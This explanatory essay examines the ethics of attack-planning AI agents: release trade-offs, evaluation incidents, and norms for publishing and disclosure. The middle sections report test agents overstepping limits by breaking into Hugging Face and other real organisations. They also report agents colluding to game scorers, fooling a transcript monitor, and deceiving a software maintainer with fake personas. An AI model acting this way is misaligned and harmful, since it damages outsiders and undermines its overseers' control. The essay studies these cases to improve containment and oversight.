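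The best reply is that researchers can study an agent without releasing it. AISI measures what models can do and publishes the results without giving readers a working attack system. Defenders can get much of the warning from those results. The need to prepare is therefore a strong reason to build and test agents under controlled conditions, but a weaker reason to release them.

When Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, it asked why anyone should keep developing and releasing models that people can misuse on this scale, and answered that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. Its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse data from the campaign. This is good evidence that Claude is useful to defenders, but Anthropic's staff would have had Claude even if the company had never released it. To justify release, Anthropic also has to show that outside defenders gain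 enough from having the model, and that a more restricted service would not give them most of that gain.

Some researchers have also argued that their prototype is too weak for real misuse. Happe noticed a tension in the first version of the Incalmo paper, which reported strong results but also suggested that Incalmo could do limited harm because it had only five exploits. Happe and colleagues think recent improvements in models have weakened this kind of argument in general. The claim of weakness also fits badly with the argument that such agents help defenders prepare, because an agent too weak to attack a company is a poor stand-in for the attackers the company will face.

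### Cheaper tests, more repairs

Many organisations never hire a red team because they cannot afford one. The model use for an agent's successful attack typically costs a few hundred dollars at most. A professional test costs more than the model use, because someone has to agree the test's limits with the owner, check the findings and explain them. The price could still fall far enough to bring in many new customers, and Happe and colleagues accept that agents could improve security at organisations that now go untested.

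A test makes a network safer only if somebody repairs what it finds. An organisation that could not afford a tester may not be able to afford an engineer to make the repairs either. AI agents lower the cost of finding weaknesses equally for defenders and criminals, but criminals do not have to pay for repairs.

Owners also have some advantages. They can give the agent inside knowledge of the network and run it as often as they like before an attacker arrives. They also don't have to repair everything at once. An attacker needs only one remaining path, but the owner can block a path by breaking any link in it. If a test reveals the whole path, an owner with a small budget can choose the cheapest effective repair. At Equifax, separating the databases or protecting the stored passwords would have made the flaw in the dispute portal far less damaging.

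The best figures on what happens once testing becomes cheap come from software makers. Happe and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, identified 423 security fixes in April 2026, nearly 20 times the 2025 average of 21.5 a month. Claude Mythos Preview accounted for 271 fixes in a single Firefox release.

The number of fixes does not measure how many attacks were prevented, since criminals might never have found many of the flaws. Finding mistakes in a program is also a different task from planning a route through a company network. Mozilla has engineers who can repair the flaws and a way to send the repairs to users, which a small company may lack. It was also using a model that Anthropic had not made available to the public, so its results do not show that defenders would have gained as much if criminals had received the model on the same day.

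Language models at first made more work for the maintainers of cURL, a tool for moving data that runs on billions of devices. The maintainers paid outsiders who reported security flaws. Historically, about 15 percent of reports were valid, but in 2025 the figure fell to 5 percent, largely because people were sending in flaws that language models had invented. The number of reports also reached a record. In early 2026 the maintainers stopped paying for reports.

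The reports then became much better. Daniel Stenberg, cURL's founder, described "spending multiple hours a day looking at good bug reports", and the maintainers began using language models themselves. Users of cURL gain when the maintainers fix real flaws, but the work falls on a small group of people who never asked for it. Good reports are in one way harder to handle than bad ones, because the maintainers cannot responsibly ignore them.

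The pressure extends beyond cURL. March and April 2026 saw the highest monthly numbers of publicly catalogued flaws since the main catalogue began in 1999. Happe and colleagues also cite research on bug reports written to trick maintainers or their software into adding a weakness. The attack cost about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated defences caught only about 62 percent of attempts.

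### Who gains first

Happe and colleagues expect attackers to gain more in the short term, even if agents eventually give more organisations access to good security. An attacker can use a better agent the day it appears, but a defender has to confirm a weakness, prepare a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and install it on every affected machine. Defensive agents may restore the balance later, but attackers can mislead them, for example by hiding instructions in material the agents read.

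The balance may shift toward defenders over time. A program such as Firefox has a backlog of old flaws, which shrinks with each repair unless programmers add new flaws just as fast. Company networks may benefit less because staff keep creating accounts, connecting machines and making new configuration mistakes, so testing them is more like regular maintenance.

Some security professionals are more confident, and think established measures can largely control the danger. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne argues that businesses should concentrate on hardening their systems, and that talk of doom distracts from this. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends monitoring agents, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour. Ciaran Martin, a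 former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejected a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He called it "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the swarm would survive or escape the police.

These experts were mainly answering fears about AI systems that escape human control. Hartman's measures are for companies to use on their own agents, and criminals will not use them. Guerrero-Saade's advice is more relevant to crime, because a hardened system is more difficult to enter whoever is behind the attack.

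The JadePuffer case supports that advice. The agent got in through a flaw with a 2025 catalogue number, according to Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), so an up-to-date server would probably have blocked its first step. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) takes a similarly calm view but notes that the agent retried failed steps without help, which raised its chance of success.

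Zero Energy is the best evidence against relying on ordinary measures alone, because the strongest models got past its automatic protection every time. A security team might have stopped them, but many organisations don't have one.

The two views are mostly compatible. Ordinary measures would probably stop many of the attackers now using agents if the owners of vulnerable networks applied them. But Equifax, a large company with much to lose, failed to install one update, and schools usually have far fewer resources. The forecast of a short-term gain to attackers is therefore most convincing for organisations that are slow to make repairs, and less convincing for software makers with early access to strong models. Firefox's count of 423 fixes, among the clearest figures on either side, favours the defenders.

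### A sum with invented figures

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an attack-planning agent that would save 2,000 honest users a total of $20 million by preventing intrusions. Attackers would gain $15 million if the agent is the first of its kind, but only $3 million if they can already get a substitute. They would gain $40 million if somebody later plugs a better model into the agent.

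The table gives the balance in millions of dollars. The last column assumes that victims lose $2 for every $1 attackers gain, because an intrusion also interrupts business and costs money to clean up.

| Situation | Users save | Attackers gain | Balance | Balance if victims lose double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is new | 20 | 15 | +5 | −10 |
| A substitute exists | 20 | 3 | +17 | +14 |
| Somebody plugs in a better model | 20 | 40 | −20 | −60 |

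If victims lose only what attackers gain, the company should release the agent in the first two situations and withhold it in the third, even though its code is the same in all three. The verdict for a new agent is fragile because it changes once victims lose more than about $1.33 for each dollar attackers gain ($20 million divided by $15 million).

The company also has to decide before it knows what models will come later. Suppose a substitute exists today, and p is the probability that somebody runs the harness with a better model. The expected balance is 17(1 − p) − 20p, which falls to zero when p is 17/37, or about 46 percent. If victims lose twice as much, it falls to zero at about 19 percent. Better models have been appearing every few months, so a company that offers a harness as a free download should probably treat an upgrade as close to certain.

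This makes the $40 million figure crucial, and it has to be a marginal figure like the others. If criminals could gain $38 million by putting the better model into a rival harness, releasing this harness would add only $2 million, and most of the harm would come from releasing the model. The better model might also help honest users, but their savings would have to double, to $40 million, to match the criminals' gain.

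When a substitute exists, the benefit should also be measured against it. If honest users can legally use the substitute too, and would save $18 million with it, the new agent saves them only another $2 million. That is less than the $3 million it gives attackers, so the verdict reverses again. A company that counts only the harm its agent adds beyond the substitute can therefore count the full $20 million benefit only if honest users cannot get the substitute, as in Rad's example of a black market.

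Even the $20 million is open to question. If the 2,000 users would have hired testers anyway, and the agent does the same work for less, they save money but suffer no fewer intrusions. Saving on fees is a benefit, but it is a weaker reason to expose other people to crime than a fall in successful attacks would be.

### People who never agreed

The table already reflects a moral judgement, because it includes a thief's profit only as a measure of harm. Hardly anyone thinks such profit should count in favour of a release. If a thief's gain counted the same as anyone else's money, it would cancel most of the victim's loss, and theft would look almost harmless.

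Even if the agent does more good than harm overall, the harm can also fall on people who don't benefit. The 2,000 users chose the agent and benefit from it, but the victims of the attacks did not choose it, and many of them may be bystanders, like the consumers whose data Equifax lost. Two of the principles that Formosa and colleagues proposed apply here. Autonomy applies because the victims had no say in the risk, and justice applies because they bear it for somebody else's benefit.

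The argument that the winners could compensate the losers supports the release only if the winners actually pay, because money that users could have paid doesn't help a victim. If a substitute exists and victims lose $3 million, each user could pay $1,500 into a fund and still be $8,500 better off. If users did this, victims would have much less to complain about, although no payment makes a leaked medical record private again.

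Requiring consent from everyone at risk would be too strict. Software companies could then hardly ever publish details of a flaw, because doing so always exposes users who have not yet installed the fix. People accept many such risks from others, partly because they benefit from the same practice themselves. This reasoning applies to attack-planning agents to some extent, since anyone who uses the internet gains something from better-tested networks. It applies less to people whose data is held by organisations that will never run a test.

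Even if a company may impose some risk without consent, it should not impose more than it needs to. Suppose the benefits of releasing a new agent exceed the harms by $5 million, and that checking users' identities would cost $1 million and spare victims $2 million in losses. The company should make the checks, even though the benefits would exceed the harms without them. If the checks cost $3 million instead, they would reduce the net benefit by $1 million. Justice may still be a reason to make them, since the people who benefit from the agent would be paying to protect people who do not.

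## Testing an agent without harming outsiders

Testing an agent can endanger people who never agreed to the risk, just as releasing one does. Evaluators turn off an agent's safeguards to measure its full ability, so if it reaches someone else's machine outside the test, it has fewer restraints than an ordinary customer's agent would.

Sealing the test off from the internet protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic, since human intruders go online to download tools and look things up. Evaluators also have to decide how secure the seal should be before the test has shown how capable the agent is.

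In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of real organisations. In both cases the isolation around the test had failed.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a given software flaw. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

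In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous cyber work for customers. The models also had only short, general instructions, whereas OpenAI's coding product tells them to stay within bounds. The test included 198 tasks that no model has solved, some of which are probably impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately but discussed tasks with one another, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among these unsolved ones.

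OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. These agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

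The agents took credentials, some private data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reported that OpenAI also counted four compromised accounts on four online services.

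OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an internal service fails, staff find that agents had gained administrator control of it. |
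| 7 July | Cyber tests resume after some repairs. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without naming a culprit. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |
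| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. According to The Decoder, it had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI made the connection. It had also begun its own investigation, although the first commercial models it tried refused much of the work.

OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running, shut down the research model and locked away its files. It has since put more barriers between tests and the internet, and extended automatic monitoring of models' reasoning to its tests.

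### Anthropic's search of its own records

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking whether its models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems.

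All six were capture-the-flag exercises in environments that the evaluator Irregular had built. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue, and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. Three organisations were affected:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name matched that of its fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised each time that the system was real, and carried on.
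- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen outside systems ran it in the hour or so before the site removed it, and Mythos used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest of these attacks dated from April. The transcripts, which record what each model wrote and did, contained signs of the attacks, but nobody had reviewed them closely enough to notice. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, identified the attacks the next day and notified Irregular and the three victims on 27 July. It had trouble reaching one of the victims, and the other two had not noticed the attacks.

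In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. The July review had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, or one in 23,501. That rate is a poor guide to the danger of the next test, because all the attacks happened in one evaluator's environments and four of the six runs hit the same company. Even a rate of one in 20,000 would be too high for a large programme, because 20,000 independent runs would then have a 63 percent chance of harming at least one outsider. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack, and their runs were not independent, because one agent's discovery quickly became available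 to hundreds of others.

### Whether the models knew the targets were real

Anthropic first said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had false information and often described the internet as a simulation. It withdrew this judgement in September, after experiments suggested that Mythos 5 had reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion.

Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time and asked whether each came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent to be real. During the attack, Mythos had clearly interpreted about 1 percent as real. In another experiment, Anthropic returned the model to a point just before it committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. It then mentioned that possibility 88 percent of the time, up from about 11 percent, but was about as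 likely as before to take the next step in the attack. It abandoned its original route only when told outright that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet.

These results make it harder to blame the whole episode on a badly configured test, but they do not excuse the testers, who had given the model a false description of its surroundings and set no boundaries. Mythos stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder that only the named machines were in scope came immediately before its next action, but 40 percent of the time when three of its own turns came in between.

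In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain much of the improvement. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it is unclear what they would do on a real network. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models have learned to behave better or to recognise a test. Until this is settled, testers can't safely count a model's good behaviour as part of the containment.

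### What testers owe outsiders

Testers' first duty is to match the containment to the agent's capability, and to assume the agent is more capable than previous tests have shown. A barrier that was adequate for last year's model may fail to contain a newer one.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July, with internet access deliberately switched on so that agents could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough.

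Anthropic has since asked outside evaluators to meet stricter conditions before testing unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes a sealed environment the default and tells evaluators to verify the seal before every test. Evaluators should also first let the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that each task has a solution, and state the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "you do not have internet access" because the second is false if somebody has left the internet on by mistake.

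A tester's second duty is to pause the test at the first serious sign of trouble. If a day's pause costs $50,000 and a break-in would cost outsiders $5 million, pausing is worthwhile when it removes more than a 1 percent chance of a break-in, even though 99 out of 100 such pauses might turn out to be unnecessary. Because the tester pays for the pause but outsiders bear the cost of a break-in, a tester that considers only its own costs will continue too often.

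OpenAI's staff had no rule that favoured stopping when they made this decision on 27 June. The company now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This change is probably more important than the better monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its new monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but an earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

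Monitors can also be misled. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads transcripts after the event, missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led it to classify the internet as simulated. A separate live monitor that can block actions caught the behaviour reliably. Evaluators should therefore monitor an agent's connections as well as its stated intentions while the test is running. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of noticing it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

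Victims need to hear about an attack quickly because they may have to replace stolen credentials and check whether the intruder changed anything. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link, and Anthropic took three days, over a weekend, to notify its victims. Discovering the attacks took much longer, about a week for OpenAI and months for some of Anthropic's. A promise to notify victims promptly therefore does little good unless the tester also looks for victims. Other evaluators have started looking. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

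Repair starts with removing whatever the agent left behind. AISI worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, to do this and to tell the users its agents had interacted with. The victim inevitably has to do some of the work. Hugging Face had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, most of which had failed. An organisation that ran the test for its own purposes should at least offer to pay for such work, whatever the law requires.

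Outside review matters because a company that investigates itself has reasons to prefer a mild explanation. METR and Redwood had access to about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models for the analysis. They worked on site for only six days and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR says the report notes any removals that were important to its conclusions.

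The larger limitation was that the investigators examined how the agents behaved but did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. Nearly all their data also came from 7 July or later. Their report is therefore strong evidence about the agents but contains very little about the decision on 27 June. That evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which deserves some credit for publishing it.

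Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), however, METR staff worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but a review that the company cannot block still deserves more weight.

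### Accident or negligence?

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", and a spokesperson called it unprecedented in a statement to Fortune (2026). This account has some merit. The agents used previously unknown flaws, and hundreds of them cooperated in ways that OpenAI had not planned. The staff who let the run continue in June were looking at suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own systems, during a test designed to produce such activity.

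But a tester can foresee a danger without knowing exactly how it will come about. By 5 July OpenAI knew that agents under test had taken control of one of its internal services, and two days later it restarted its cyber tests. It had repaired the flaws it knew about but did not yet understand how the agents were working together, because its incident-response leaders did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. Shortly before it disclosed the attack, OpenAI also published a post describing other occasions when the same research model had escaped from its test environments, according to Fortune (2026).

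Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that models now have so many capabilities that people can lose track of any one of them. This may well be true, but it is a reason for stronger containment. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, quotes a similar point from Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security company NyxLab. Gan argues that people who give an AI system a goal and let it choose the means should not be surprised when it goes beyond what they intended.

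The first failure of isolation looks like an honest accident. The decision to continue in June and the quick restart in July are harder to excuse. They look like foreseeable negligence in the everyday sense, though not necessarily in the legal sense.

Anthropic had fewer warnings but a simpler problem. Its models used basic techniques, and checking that internet access was really off would probably have prevented all four incidents. No alarm went off, partly because nobody was watching the tests live. Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. To its credit, it looked for attacks that the victims it first reached had not noticed, and it published a harsher account of them six weeks later. Although this does not make the earlier precautions adequate, such openness deserves encouragement, because a company that expects only punishment may decide not to look.

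AISI is also open to criticism. Its agents began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public warning. AISI had chosen to give them internet access, so it could not blame a containment failure. It had not told them to leave real systems alone or to avoid deceiving people.

### Should the tests go on?

A developer that stops testing its model won't know what the model can do. If it releases the model anyway, its customers, including any criminals among them, will find out on live networks where nobody is ready to stop it. The developer would also have to guess which safeguards the model needs. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's. It has since added tests for that behaviour, which it could hardly have designed without knowing what had gone wrong.

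A developer could avoid this danger by neither testing nor releasing the model, but other developers would not have to do the same. If AISI and its American counterpart had refused to test Kimi K3, for example, its developer could still have released it, and defenders would have known less about what to expect.

This is a good argument for testing agents, but not for every way of testing them. A properly sealed test would have given Hugging Face almost everything it gained from ExploitGym. The models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range had no internet access, and the result was still among the most informative of the year. Testers can accept some loss of realism and report it as a limitation, as AISI did.

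Testers may also be switching off more safeguards than they need to. Unlike a filter that blocks hacking, an instruction to leave other people's machines alone usually would not hide the skill under test. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness from its coding product cut its models' tendency to attack systems outside an ExploitGym task by more than 99 percent. OpenAI designed these experiments after the incident, and Mythos 5 tended to drift away from a reminder, which suggests that instructions will sometimes fail. But they take so little effort to add that a tester should need a reason to leave them out.

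Anthropic has resumed its cyber tests under the new conditions, which seems reasonable for sealed environments that people have checked. Tests on the open internet are harder to defend. AISI now requires a specific justification for each one and is building monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen. At a minimum, the tester should be able to explain why a sealed test would not be enough, and should have somebody on duty with the authority to end the run.

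## Publishing the research

The barriers around a test protect outsiders only while the agent stays behind them. Once researchers publish an agent's code, other people can run it anywhere. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to report the work, what to tell readers about misuse, whether to share the code and prompts (the written instructions that steer the model), and whom to warn before publishing.

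The best-known ethical guidance for this field is the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, trace it to a controversy around 2009 over botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Researchers disagreed about whether they could infiltrate these networks to study them. The Menlo Report has four principles:

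- Respect for persons: let people decide for themselves whether to take part, usually by asking for informed consent, and protect those who cannot decide.
- Beneficence: avoid doing harm, and weigh the likely benefits of the research against the likely harms.
- Justice: share the benefits and burdens of the research fairly.
- Respect for law and public interest: obey the law, be open about methods and results, and be accountable for them.

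These principles do not settle whether to release an agent, because under the fourth, researchers should be open about their methods, while the second may require them to withhold some. The botnet controversy also concerned harm that researchers might do during a study, whereas much of the danger from an attack-planning agent comes later, from people who use what the researchers published.

### Whether to publish at all

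An early test of this question came in February 2024 with *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, by Fang, Bindu and colleagues. The team gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a web browser, some public documents about hacking and a detailed prompt. GPT-4 exploited 11 of 15 flaws in websites built for the experiment, while the eight open models they tried exploited none.

Reporting such a result warns model-makers and website owners, but it also tells criminals that the approach is worth trying. That may be most of what a skilled criminal needs to know, since the agent took as few as 85 lines of code. Criminals would probably have found out before long anyway. Happe and colleagues cite a June 2025 OpenAI report that described malicious users starting to research such agents. Defenders had less reason to experiment and could easily have kept assuming that a chatbot was no threat to their websites. Publishing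 the finding therefore seems right in most cases, even if the researchers withhold some of the method.

There may be exceptions to open publication. Biologists have special procedures for research that could help somebody make a weapon, and Happe and colleagues suggest something similar for security. A review board would judge how far a new model could spread dangerous abilities before its makers published it. A model that could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself should stay in an isolated laboratory.

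Few boards are ready for this job. Only one of the papers that Happe reviewed in 2025 mentioned an ethics board, and Hantke and colleagues cite earlier work on university boards' lack of technical expertise. They also describe a recurring complaint that ethical review often happens only after the research is finished. By then the researchers have spent months on the work and need to publish it. One proposal is to register a study's plan beforehand, as medical researchers do, so that a reviewer could suggest a safer design while the team could still adopt it.

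### What to say about misuse

Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences, so conference rules strongly influence what they write. The four leading security conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, ACM CCS and NDSS. USENIX Security began requiring an ethics section in every paper in 2025. According to Hantke and colleagues, the conference rejected more than 20 percent of submissions in the first round, mainly because they lacked this section.

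The leading conferences have introduced ethics policies and research ethics committees, and increasingly ask for ethics statements. But in 2026 they still had no common standard, so a paper that satisfied one conference could break the rules of another. A conference's requirements can also change from one year to the next.

Authors can meet a conference's requirement to write about ethics without thinking much about it. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the research community, and several warned that too many rules would encourage mere compliance. Authors might, for example, ask a language model to write the ethics section.

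Happe and Jürgen Cito have twice examined what researchers write about ethics in papers on agents that plan attacks. In their 2025 audit, 13 of 15 prototypes came with some mention of ethics, and researchers had released code or other materials for 10. But a mention can be very brief. One paper covered dual use in a single sentence, within an explanation of how the researchers had secured their own equipment.

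Happe and Cito returned to the subject in *Ethics Statements in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Agent Research* (2026). According to Happe and colleagues, who cite the paper, it found that the main motivation for such research is to prepare defenders, and that researchers often describe their prototypes as too weak for real misuse.

In their 2025 audit, Happe and Cito noted that the safeguards researchers describe typically protect the researchers' own systems, and not necessarily other people. About half the papers described a sandbox, a sealed environment that keeps an agent away from other machines. A sandbox stops the researchers' copy of the agent from causing an accident, but anyone who downloads the code can run it without one. Protecting the public requires measures that still work after publication, such as withholding a dangerous component or explaining how to detect the agent. Only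 three papers in the audit gave specific advice on detection or suggested repairs for the weaknesses their agent found.

An audit of this kind covers only what researchers reported, and they may have done more. A team could have warned a model-maker without mentioning it, and many of the papers appeared before any conference required an ethics section. Three of the papers in Happe and Cito's 2025 audit were their own, and they had released everything from all three. This gives them a reason to favour openness, but it also makes their criticism of the field's safeguards more credible, because the criticism applies to them too.

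*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of research on these agents, acknowledges that criminals could use it as a reference. It then says that people recognise the value to defence as "much greater than the risk of them being abused". That may be true, but an ethics statement that makes this comparison needs to give reasons for it, whatever its length.

Happe and colleagues want conferences and journals to make authors answer more specific questions: how much the work helps defenders compared with attackers, what safeguards it has, whether anyone could undo the release, and how easily other people could use the agent. Researchers who build a harness should also explain which actions it refuses, which it cannot reliably refuse, and what somebody could do by modifying it. A language model could write plausible answers to these questions too, but a reviewer could check many of them against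 the rest of the paper.

### Sharing code and prompts

Fang and colleagues withheld their prompt and the detailed steps of their method, but offered them to researchers on request. They believed the likely harm of a public release outweighed the benefits. They did much the same two months later with *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), this time after OpenAI had explicitly asked them not to release the prompt. In that study, GPT-4 was given descriptions of 15 flaws and exploited 87 percent of them. The flaws were already public, but some users would not yet have repaired them.

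The researchers who created the CyBench puzzles released their code instead. In a passage that Happe quotes, they argue that science depends on other people being able to reproduce a result. Hiding the code can make that impossible, although sharing it does not guarantee success. They also wanted other researchers to build on their work.

Fang and colleagues defend their secrecy partly as normal practice, since security researchers often describe an attack in general terms without giving instructions. That is true of attacks on a single unrepaired flaw, but less so of general tools, which security professionals have long published. Happe and Cito argued in 2025 that a harness is more like a general tool than an attack on a single flaw.

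The better argument for withholding the prompt is that it greatly improved GPT-4's performance. Without the detailed prompt and the documents, GPT-4 did about as badly as GPT-3.5, which exploited only 1 of the 15 website flaws. A competent programmer could have written a substitute, so secrecy mainly delayed attackers and excluded the least skilled. Secrecy would also have become less useful as newer models needed less guidance.

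Secrecy also makes research results harder to explain. Another team had tested agents similar to those of Fang and colleagues and got much worse results. Fang and colleagues could not tell why, because that team had not released the details of its agent, but they suspected that the prompt was largely responsible. Readers of their own paper have the same difficulty, since Fang and colleagues withheld their prompt. A government that sees very different scores for similar agents needs to know whether one model is more dangerous or one team wrote better instructions.

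Other scientists need the code to reproduce the results, but it doesn't have to be public. Sharing it on request could meet much of this need if somebody checks who is asking and keeps answering for years. But authors change jobs, and they may trust a famous laboratory more readily than an unknown student with an equally good reason to ask.

CyBench has a stronger argument for openness because it is mainly a test. A test is much more useful when everyone uses the same one, and a set of puzzles is of little use to an attacker. This argument does not apply to a working attack-planning agent, which is useful to an attacker for the same reasons it is useful to a security tester.

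Researchers can also decide separately whether to publish each part of their work. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that lures AI attackers into a fake copy of the system they are attacking. The authors plan to release their tasks, scoring programs, deception software and containment set-up. They are withholding the working exploits and the attackers' full transcripts and command logs, because these contain complete attacks.

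In *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), by contrast, Happe, Aaron Kaplan and Cito released their benchmarks, prototypes and all their logs so that defenders could study the traces an agent leaves. Both decisions about logs are reasonable. Defenders can learn what to look for from the logs of an agent that mostly fails, and criminals get little help from them. But as agents improve, their logs become closer to instructions for an attack.

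Publishing some parts of a project and restricting others is easiest when the new idea is a defence. When the new idea is a better attacker, the part other scientists want is also the most dangerous. For research that improves both attack and defence, Happe and colleagues now recommend controlled access to the attacking components, a stricter position than Happe and Cito took in 2025.

European researchers may also have a legal reason for caution. The EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Happe and colleagues warn that releasing an agent under an open-source licence might count as putting it into service, and that the exemption might then no longer apply.

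### Whom to warn first

Coordinated disclosure gives researchers a clear procedure for a single flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix. It then waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If criminals are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90. These deadlines exist because vendors sometimes used to delay repairs or threaten to sue the people who reported flaws. Some researchers responded by publishing without warning the vendor.

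Coordinated disclosure, in which researchers delay publishing a software flaw so that it can be repaired first, works because one organisation can make the repair, and the details are of little use to criminals once users have installed it. With an attack-planning agent, the owners of every vulnerable network would have to make repairs, and there is no date by which they will all have finished. The agent also becomes more useful to criminals as better models appear.

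The company that makes the model is the closest equivalent to a software vendor. In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, the first version of the Incalmo paper, Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025) said they planned to notify the major model providers before publication so that the providers could add protections. In the meantime, the team withheld the code, although reviewers could request it. Happe and Cito wondered to whom the team could disclose anything, since the tests ran on simulated networks. Model providers are a reasonable choice because they can train a model to refuse such attacks or watch for customers who attempt them.

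A model-maker can't fix the problem the way a software vendor fixes a flaw. Stricter refusals also obstruct honest testers, and a company that has released a model's weights cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. If researchers wait until every model is safe, they will never publish. A warning to the model-maker therefore justifies delaying publication for a few months, until a fixed date, much like Project Zero's deadline.

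A model provider's advice also deserves some scepticism. OpenAI may have had good safety reasons for asking Fang and colleagues to withhold their prompt, but a company also benefits when fewer people can show that its product can break into websites. In the later version of their paper, Singer and colleagues acknowledge that such research could damage providers' reputations and lead to regulation that reduces their profits. Researchers should take a provider's request seriously but need not always comply.

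If an agent finds a specific flaw in somebody's product or website, researchers still have the usual duty to tell the owner, but they sometimes cannot reach the owner. Fang and colleagues ran their agent on about 50 real websites and found a flaw in one, but could not find contact details for the site's creator. They decided to keep the site's identity secret until they could report the flaw. This protected the site from readers of the paper but left the flaw in place. Luckily, the site did not record personal information.

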